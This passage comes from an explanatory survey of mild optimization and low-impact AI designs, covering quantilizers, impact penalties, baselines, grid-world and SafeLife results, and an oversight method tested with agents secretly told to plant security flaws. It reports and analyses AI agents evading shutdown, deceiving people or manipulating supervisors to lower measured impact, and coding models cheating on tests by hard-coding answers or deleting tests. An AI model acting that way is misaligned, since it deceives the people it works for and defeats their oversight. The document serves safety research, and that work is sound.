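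On this view, quantilization is just a way of restricting an AI's output, which MIRI researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory. Twenty bits are enough to specify one program out of a million, and a short program can be dangerous. But the converse holds only if the base distribution favours short descriptions, and the distribution of human behaviour doesn't. A person could describe "run this unknown program with full permissions" in a few words, yet a car painter would almost never do it. If its probability among painters' plans is one in a trillion, a quantilizer with q equal to one in a million chooses it at most one time in a million. The argument is also based only on a comparison of scores, whereas a quantilizer is meant to limit harm that the score leaves out.

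### Experiments from 2019

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. In the first, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line on a hill, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward at the ankle. The third was a pinball game with the score as the proxy, and the designers didn't want the agent to collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

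The base distributions came from people playing 901 episodes for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the episodes by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the episodes and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers earned high proxy rewards but did badly at what the designers wanted. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks but compared less well with plain imitation. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly did better than imitation, but larger values of q brought no substantial improvement. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation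 on the other two tasks.

Contrary to the theory, the best result came from the robot task. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because its proxy could only overrate performance. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. Carey notes that the theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, while these networks were trained only on samples from the base distribution and copied them imperfectly. The experiments support limiting optimization in some way over full maximization, but they give little reason to prefer a quantilizer to an imitator.

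### Why an intermediate amount of pressure can be best

Marklund and colleagues give a more general argument for limiting optimization pressure. Their theorems depend on two reference points. One is the best expected outcome from a policy chosen with no information about either the environment or people's preferences, like the untrained robot that falls over. The other is the best expected outcome from a capable agent that knows the environment but maximizes a reward unrelated to people's preferences. In the situations they consider, the second is far worse than the first. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two.

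Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain if a perfect maximizer of it is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with probability V, and the other with a probability slightly above the value of maximizing an unrelated reward. D is large when maximizing an unrelated reward almost always leads to a bad outcome.

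Dividing by p reflects the need for the proxy to identify more than one good outcome, since any single outcome may be impossible in the actual environment. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designers need to identify about a million good ones before they can expect one to be attainable.

The amount of information the proxy needs depends heavily on the inputs. If V is 0.5 and the other coin's probability is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p equal to one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about preferences, but not obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total by supposing that a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

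The theorem assumes that people's preferences are independent of what the agent can attain, so knowing what is possible doesn't help predict what is desirable. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of any other. Taken literally, the second assumption is false, since someone who dislikes one street being flooded will also dislike the next one being flooded. A further theorem partly relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a value, with the groups still independent of each other. The bound then depends on how attainable each group is. If similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, grouping them hardly helps. Neither theorem would cover a proxy that generalized across groups, as learned reward models are supposed to.

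The positive result, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", needs neither of these assumptions. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from that mixture.

This is the KL-penalized objective again, with λ in place of 1/β. At λ = 0 the agent is harmless and useless, and as λ grows it approaches a maximizer. If there is some chance that a few of the uninformed policies are really better than others, then however little information the designers can supply, there is a proxy that requires no more than that information, and some λ above zero, for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy.

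The theorem shows that a useful setting exists for a well-chosen proxy, but not that one exists for every proxy. In Wahi's second example, true reward falls from the start, so more pressure never helps. The theorem also doesn't show how large the gain is or how to find the right λ. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, locates the peak for best-of-N and its variants, but it needs examples scored by the true reward as well as by the proxy. Without an independent measure of what they want, designers can't tell from a rising proxy score when to stop.

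## How can an agent's effects on the world be limited?

The penalty that most low-impact designs subtract from the task reward has three parts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general form as

task reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the current state of the world, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state designers compare it with. The function d measures how far the world deviates from the baseline, and β is the penalty weight. Designers can choose the baseline, the measure and the weight separately.

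A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. If the penalty is the right size, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase isn't worth the penalty for breaking it.

### The world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* gives the agent the utility

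U = u − μR,

where u is the task score, R the penalty and μ its weight. The task score has a ceiling, so that the agent can't make up for an enormous impact with an enormous gain on its task. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the switch-on signal crossing an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't.

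The two worlds will always differ in the positions of their atoms, so the comparison has to be coarser. The designers describe each possible world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such list:

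R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the quantities. Designers hope that it couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities. They have to leave out any that directly reveal whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use.

Taken literally, this formula works badly with so many quantities, because any complete list of values is extremely improbable with or without the AI. Suppose that a million lists are equally likely without the AI, and a different million are equally likely with it. The AI has changed the outcome completely, yet R is only one in a million. Adding up the differences over all the lists and halving the total would give 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

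They also sketch a measure of impact that needs no list of quantities. The designers could ask how much data about the world, say 50 years later, an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. The more data the observer would need, the lower the impact. Similarly, if no record remains of someone who may have lived in London in the 19th century, that person probably had little impact.

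Taylor and colleagues describe a version that compares the agent's policy with a *null policy* of doing nothing. The agent predicts a few key features of the world under each policy, and the penalty is the distance between the two predictions. They suggest using the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

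### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a list of features, so they looked at which states of the world the agent can still bring about. Here reach(x, y) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, it also falls as the number of steps the agent needs increases.

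A simple penalty would be 1 − reach(s, s′), which charges the agent when it can't return to the baseline. The trouble is that this reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead takes an average over the set S of all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y. A state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty, and one that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

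Suppose a robot has to cross a room. The direct path takes four steps but breaks a vase, and a detour that avoids the vase takes six. The robot loses 1 point per step. Breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable, those in which the vase is whole, and the robot receives a one-time penalty of β times that fraction. The direct path therefore scores −4 − β/2 and the detour scores −6. These scores are equal at β = 4, so the robot breaks the vase when β is below 4 and takes the detour when β is above 4.

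The same arithmetic exposes a weakness when there are many vases. Each broken vase halves the number of states that the robot can still reach, so the first adds a penalty of β/2, the second β/4 and the tenth less than β/1,000. Relative reachability therefore penalizes breaking ten vases clearly more than breaking one, but breaking a hundred hardly more than breaking ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about being able to reach them, and learning those weights from human feedback. The exact measure also takes a lot of computation, because it requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other. A world with 10,000 states has about 100 million pairs of states to check.

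### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, a method called *attainable utility preservation*. Designers often discover that they have given an agent the wrong reward and correct it, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. Such damage makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

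The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ the penalty weight. Dividing by the second sum stops the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

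In the vase example, suppose that the robot could achieve every auxiliary goal equally well by waiting, and that half of the goals require an intact vase. Breaking the vase then changes half of the total, and the robot again takes the detour once the weight exceeds 4. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for each state, except that it counts only losses.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, to discourage it from evading shutdown. An agent that people have shut down can't achieve anything, so hiding from them raises its ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains can also discourage desirable changes.

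### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting state of the world as the baseline makes the agent resist changes that it didn't cause, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the customer eats the sushi there too, and the agent has no reason to step in. But suppose the designers reward the agent for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the real vase stays whole. It does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

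Turner and colleagues avoid this with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for an effect once, when it causes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. However, comparing only the next step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it is about to break, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Simulating several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results fixes this.

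The simulation can greatly increase the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps to disable its off switch. Without the simulation, disabling the switch at once is barely better for that goal than waiting a step and disabling it then, so the unscaled penalty is 1 with the discount factor that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments. With the simulation, the action is compared with actual shutdown, and the penalty is 250.

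Even with the simulation, the penalty fails to prevent some side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open a door to leave for the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the breakage. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, when the door was shut and the vase was safe.

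The same paper formally defines interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only the impact term remains, any policy scores higher than the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues' design rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but gives no credit for tasks that would have been impossible under the baseline. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the agent gets no reward for saving it. They proved that this design removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where it also produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

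However, running the baseline from the start brings back the problem with the rescued vase. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did, but people want only the first. *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, proposes a compromise in which the comparison goes back only a limited number of steps. Reversing a recent change is often harmless, but reversing an old one can hurt people who have since made plans around it. This would limit the damage, but it can't distinguish closing the door from putting the vase back, since both happen within a few steps of the action they undo.

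Doing nothing can also be a bad default. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. An agent driving the car then gets no stepwise penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a default such as following the road, but a default that suits every task is hard to define.

### Results in small grid worlds

In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in small grid worlds, with 20 runs of each. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes, and their behaviour was scored from 0 for unsafe to 1 for best. In one world, a box blocked the way to the goal. Agents with no penalty, and those with the simple penalty for being unable to return, pushed the box into a corner and scored 0. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.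 On the sushi task, these agents scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two. On the task with the vase on the belt, agents did well with every measure when using the stepwise baseline, but with most measures they put the vase back when using the inaction baseline.

The researchers used information that designers would lack. For each agent, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the true objective, which was hidden from the agent. They also gave each agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

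Turner and colleagues tested their agent in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The main version of the agent planned nine steps ahead and used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards, though as few as five were enough for a simpler version.

| Agent | Crate in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
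| Attainable utility preservation | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| The same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
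| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The version of relative reachability in this test used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and it failed in the two worlds where those choices matter. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass in all five worlds if it used a stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. The results are therefore better evidence for those two changes than for measuring goals instead of states.

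When the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1, the agent never went to its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing else, so the penalty was the full λ, which exceeded the reward of 1.

### SafeLife

Grid worlds like these have a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* and wrote that both measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Their test adapts Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and small disturbances can spread.

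In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The side effect was damage to green patterns, which did not affect the reward. The researchers measured it as the earth mover's distance between the green cells' final positions and the positions they would have had without the agent.

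Learning many auxiliary goals would have taken too long, so Turner and colleagues used one. They trained a neural network to compress views of the game into a single number and used that number as the auxiliary reward. For each task they generated four sets of eight levels and ran each agent three or five times per set, usually for 5 million steps. They compared the agent with one that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty.

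| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Agents trained with a cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than agents trained with attainable utility preservation on two of the tasks, but earned less reward. The comparison favored the cruder penalty because nothing changed by itself in three of the four tasks, which made the starting state a good baseline. In the other task, where cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

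The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easiest building task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects rather than 28%. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Using more than two auxiliary goals made the results worse, which they could not explain. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

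### Setting the penalty weight

One way to find the weight is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this was safe. The designers might lower the weight a million times with no result, and the next step might skip the useful range and make the agent dangerous. There may also be no useful range. If the news that an AI had done anything would affect politics and research, every useful action would have a large impact.

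Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. Their method adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from *overseers*. An overseer can be a smaller language model or any other program that outputs a number. From a set of candidate actions, the system picks the one with the highest value of

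U(s, a) − λ × Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score for the action, q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a violation, and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α).

Here α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises the weight λ by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen clean actions cancel one violation, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 is a violation.

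The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After t actions, the total loss equals αt plus the overall change in λ divided by η. The overall change can't grow forever. Above some level, which Overman and Bayati call λ̄, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so the system always picks the baseline action. They assume that the baseline action causes no loss, so λ then falls again and can never exceed λ̄ + η. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over t actions is therefore at most

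α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/t.

The second term shrinks towards zero as t grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires every action other than the baseline to receive some penalty.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. For each issue, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, they secretly told the agent to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. They scored each patch using ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the patch along with four random files from the project. The low-effort patch was the baseline.

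| Choice of patch | Patches with planted flaws | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, as the theorem predicts, but choosing between the patches at random, with suitable odds, would have solved almost as many issues. Picking the high-effort patch 9% of the time and the low-effort patch otherwise would also give a 5% rate of planted flaws, and would solve about 13.5% of the issues. The overseers' method solved 14.3%, which is two or three more issues. At the 25% target, its advantage over random choice is about four issues. The overseers evidently had trouble telling flawed patches from sound ones. Unlike random choice, though, their method doesn't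 require anyone to know in advance how often the agent misbehaves. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the violation rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target.

The paper also uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, target violation rates of 5%, 10% and 15% led to actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The agent's reward was about the same as without oversight at the 15% target, and about a quarter lower at the 5% target.

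The penalty in this method depends on how differently the overseers score an action from the baseline, which is not impact in the original sense. A patch that they consider much better than the baseline is penalized as heavily as one they consider much worse. Someone also has to find out whether each action was a violation, although the guarantee still holds if that feedback has bounded delays or, with a small extra error, random mistakes. Because the guarantee concerns a long-run average, it is little use when a single violation would be too many. Overman and Bayati say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

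### When every action changes everything

If impact is measured in enough detail, every action has an enormous impact. *Low-impact agency* gives the example of lifting a finger. The movement eventually alters the weather, which may delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born and history takes another course. If every action receives the maximum penalty, deliberately causing a hurricane is penalized no more than painting a car, and the penalty no longer affects the choice between actions. The agent will either do nothing or act as though it had no penalty.

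The usual fix is to count only effects that the agent can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins by that one vote. The election result is important, but Alice's chance beforehand was about 50% with or without the AI, so the measured impact is close to zero. If the AI had rigged the election, her chance would have risen to nearly 100%, and the measured impact would have been large.

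An agent that releases a poison without knowing who will die is still penalized if the number of deaths is among the quantities it predicts, because that number rises whoever the victims are. A more serious difficulty is that the measured impact of the same action goes up as the agent learns to foresee more of its effects, so a penalty weight that worked in training may later be far too high.

Even when an agent's effects are predictable, a measure of impact can focus on the wrong ones. *Low-impact agency* describes an AI that realizes it has pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Designers therefore have to specify which changes matter, which requires some of the human values that low impact was supposed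 to make unnecessary.

The review argues that the task is still easier than specifying those values in full. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event, even though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. When people disagree about the size of an impact, designers could use the highest estimate. The review also suggests training a model on human ratings of impact. It reports no experiment, however, and an agent might learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

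### Effects that people want

Some large effects are the purpose of the task, as when an agent builds a house so that a homeless person can move in. Suppose one feature the agent tracks is the number of nights the new owner spends indoors over the next year. The number is 0 under the null policy and 365 with the house. The earth mover's distance between the two predictions is 365 nights, all of which counts as impact. If the agent builds the house but locks the owner out, the distance falls to 0.

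Taylor and colleagues suggested using Judea Pearl's formal theory of causal counterfactuals to exempt the consequences of achieving the goal from the penalty. An agent building a house, for example, would calculate what would change if the house were never finished, and it wouldn't be penalized for those changes. But this exempts too much. If an agent paints a car with pink paint that copies itself, the spread of the paint also follows from the car being painted, so it would be exempt too.

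A narrower rule would exempt only effects that follow from most ways of completing the task. It would exempt people noticing the new colour, which happens after almost any paint job, but not painting the whole street, which very few paint jobs involve. This rule still fails for some tasks. If most ways of shutting down a damaged nuclear plant release some radioactivity, the rule would exempt the release, even though people would want the agent to prevent it.

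Armstrong and Levinstein also propose changing the comparison so that success is no longer surprising. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random generator picks one if the AI is off, and the owners make an announcement if the chosen stock beats all the others. The penalty then compares two worlds in which the announcement is made, one where the AI chose the stock and one where the random generator did. The owners get rich in both worlds, so getting rich adds nothing to the measured impact, but manipulating the stock market still does. In the house example, the comparison could be with a world in which the owner got a similar house without the AI, so locking the owner out would no longer lower the penalty. The method works best when success without the AI is reasonably likely, which rules out many of the tasks for which people would most want a powerful AI.

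For a task that no one could otherwise achieve, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing the work between two AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and the other supplies the vertical one. Each AI assumes that the other is switched off when it measures its own impact. Under that assumption, the laser will miss whatever coordinate the AI gives, so giving the right one has little measured impact. Both can therefore give the right coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is running. If two robots met on the way to the laser, each would have to act as if the other weren't there, and they don't expect the robots to behave like low-impact agents after that.

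## What goes wrong when a low-impact agent optimizes hard?

Most low-impact designs penalize the agent for its measured impact, and a maximizer keeps reducing that penalty even when it is already small. Once the car is almost certainly pink, the task score can barely rise, so nearly all the agent's remaining gains come from shrinking the λ × impact term. It will take any step that removes more measured impact than it adds, including some that are much worse than the side effects they remove.

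### Ways to lower the penalty

If the agent paints a car pink, the owner will notice and may post about it online, which changes people's memories and the data on many computers. None of this would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it all counts as impact. The agent can avoid most of this impact by tricking the owner into thinking the car is still blue. The trick itself has only a small impact, and the formula has no term for honesty that would count against it.

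An agent told to cure cancer may have a reason to kill. Suppose the impact measure tracks how many people die in a country each year. Without the agent, 600,000 would die, and with its cure, 500,000 would. The measure counts this difference of 100,000 as impact because it treats a fall in deaths the same as a rise. If the agent cures cancer and then kills 100,000 other people, it completes the task and keeps the number of deaths at 600,000. A measure that counted only extra deaths would remove this incentive, but the designers would again have to tell the agent which changes are bad.

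A stepwise baseline also helps, but it can penalize an agent for preventing harm from its own earlier work. For example, an agent might have built most of a nuclear power plant but not its safety features, with the plant about to start running. If the agent does nothing more, the plant will release radiation. The baseline therefore includes the release, and the agent incurs a penalty for preventing it.

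An agent can get a lower impact score by holding its surroundings still than by doing nothing. One simple measure adds up each object's average distance from the mean position it would have had without the agent. Suppose the wind will blow a leaf one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability, so that its mean position is in the middle. If the agent does nothing, the leaf lands a metre from the middle and the impact is 1, but if the agent glues the leaf to the middle, the impact is 0. Applied to everything, the measure rewards the agent for spreading across the galaxy and pinning all matter in place.

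The earth mover's distance doesn't have this fault, because doing nothing always has an impact of zero. But an agent that expects further tasks may still have reason to control its surroundings. While painting the first car, it could set up a system that regulates the weather, so that its later work no longer disturbs the weather unpredictably. This would reduce the impact of the later jobs, but not of the first.

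Very unlikely outcomes can also dominate the agent's planning. If a formula assigns a penalty of a trillion to an outcome with a probability of one in a million, that outcome adds a million to the expected penalty. This is far more than anything that happens to the car adds, so the agent will work on making the outcome even less likely. If penalties grow faster than probabilities shrink, there is always a rarer outcome that adds even more to the expected penalty.

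This mistake is easy to make with fractions, because they grow without limit as the denominator approaches zero. Yudkowsky once saw a penalty of this kind on a whiteboard and objected to its denominator. Attainable utility preservation divides by the total auxiliary reward the agent could attain after doing nothing, so designers have to choose auxiliary rewards that keep this total well above zero. Capping the penalty at 1 avoids the problem, since a one-in-a-million outcome then adds at most one millionth to the expected penalty.

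An agent can also reduce its impact penalty by influencing people. Suppose it gets a new task every day and predicts that its supervisor will probably ask it to cause an ice age tomorrow. If it persuades the supervisor to ask it to set the table instead, it can earn its reward with almost no penalty. Designers could stop penalizing the agent for changes that people make, but then it could persuade people to make drastic changes on its behalf.

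If an impact measure misses some kinds of change, the agent has a reason to achieve its goal through those changes. For example, an agent might have to cool a data centre under a measure that adds up how far air molecules move. Because the weather is chaotic, running the air conditioning would eventually move the molecules about as much as starting an ice age, so both plans get the same impact score. The ice age cools the building more efficiently, so a maximizer chooses it. Tracking average temperatures in each region would distinguish the two plans. Counting hurricanes would not be enough, because the agent could steer the usual number of hurricanes into industrial countries to cut the emissions that warm the data centre.

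### Two plans for one car

A small example helps show how much mild optimization would help. In plan A, the agent paints the car in the open. Painting has a measured impact of 0.008 and the neighbours' reactions add 0.002, for a total of 0.010. In plan B, the agent also puts up a screen and misleads the neighbours. This adds 0.001 but prevents their reactions, so the total is 0.009. Both plans succeed with probability 0.99.

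With λ = 1, plan A scores 0.99 − 0.010 = 0.980 and plan B scores 0.981, so a maximizer chooses B. It would choose B for any λ above zero, because the plans differ only in their penalties.

An agent that ignores differences in impact below 0.01 has no reason to prefer plan B. If it picks at random between the two plans, it conceals its work half the time. If only one of a hundred plans within the tolerance involves concealment, it conceals its work one time in a hundred. But plan B is still allowed, and if most of the easy plans involve concealment, the agent will usually conceal its work. To rule out plan B, designers would have to change the measure so that it exempts the neighbours' reactions or counts deceiving people as a large effect.

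The tolerance also has to apply to impact, not to the total score. With a penalty weight of λ = 20, the gap between the plans is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 points of score, so an agent that ignores score differences below 0.01 would choose B again. Designers who raise λ for safety could therefore make the agent optimize hard again without noticing.

A tolerance also doesn't help when the measure is badly wrong. In the cancer example, the open plan and the murderous one differ by 100,000 deaths, and no sensible tolerance would cover that. A quantilizer might do better if its base distribution came from medical researchers, since hardly any of their plans include mass murder. That rarity would provide the protection, while the impact measure would still favor the murderous plan.

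Designers could instead cap impact at, say, 0.02. Both plans would then fall under the cap, and B would have no advantage. But a maximizer has no reason to stay below the cap, so it would use the remaining 0.010 to make success slightly more certain.

### Could a perfect measure solve this?

All of these failures depend on a flaw in the measure, so one reply is that designers should fix the measure and let the agent optimize without limit. Arbital accepts this as the ideal, since a perfect measure would keep people safe however hard the agent optimized. With such a measure, optimizing hard might even be useful, because the agent would find more ways to avoid real side effects.

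Designers will struggle to know when an impact measure is perfect, because they can only test it on the plans their agents come up with, and a more capable agent comes up with others. Taylor and colleagues point out that improving a system can make it less likely to win a game in the intended way, because it gets better at finding glitches. They regard any solution as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not thinking of a particular strategy.

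A flawed measure that has worked so far may be that kind of solution. The objection applies less to mild optimization if such optimization leaves the agent with no reason to use a loophole, even one it has found. So safety shouldn't depend on the measure having no flaws, even while researchers try to perfect it.

### Harm in the finished work

A perfect impact measure would still miss some harm, because the harm can lie in what the agent was asked to make. For example, a coding agent might earn a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests. An honest fix changes 200 lines in five files, with a measured impact of 0.05. A cheat adds three lines that detect the tests and return the expected answers, with an impact of 0.001. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the honest fix scores 0.95 and the cheat scores 0.999. Without the penalty both would score 1, so here the limit on impact makes cheating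 the higher-scoring plan.

Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily help. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing, that world has no working program, so a broken program leaves things closer to the baseline than a working one does.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures how often coding models cheat in this way. It changes the unit tests in tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they conflict with the written instructions. Reiter's *do llms cheat on benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of tests that require f(2) to equal both 4 and 5. Another kind of change alters a single test, for instance so that it passes only if 7 is not prime. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass counts as cheating.

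GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases on the version with a single altered test. Kellogg (2025) also reports rates of 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. Stronger models generally cheated more.

These rates include cheats that affect the surroundings differently. A model that writes special cases for the tests changes only the code it was asked to write, so an impact limit has almost nothing to penalize. A model that deletes the failing tests damages something its users rely on. An impact measure could register that damage, but the deletion changes only one small file in a project the model has permission to edit.

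Other benchmarks record both shortcuts that change something outside the answer and shortcuts that don't have to. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), agents given programming problems could hard-code the test answers or edit the test files. The shortcuts in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) include skipping a verification step and working out the answer from metadata, which don't have to alter anything outside the answer, and tampering with the evaluation functions, which does. The US standards agency NIST describes agents that solve a task with information they weren't supposed to have, which an agent can do just by reading the solution online.

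Cheating by pleasing the grader usually looks harmless. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates tampering with tests, tools and logs from exploits contained in the answer itself, such as flattery, padding and made-up reasoning. A KL penalty at least applies to such answers, whereas an impact penalty can only compare one piece of text with another. Training can strengthen the habit. In an experiment described in *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, researchers implanted in OpenAI's o3 model beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model followed the grader more and more closely during a training run meant to improve its capabilities.

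### How often agents cheat in late 2026

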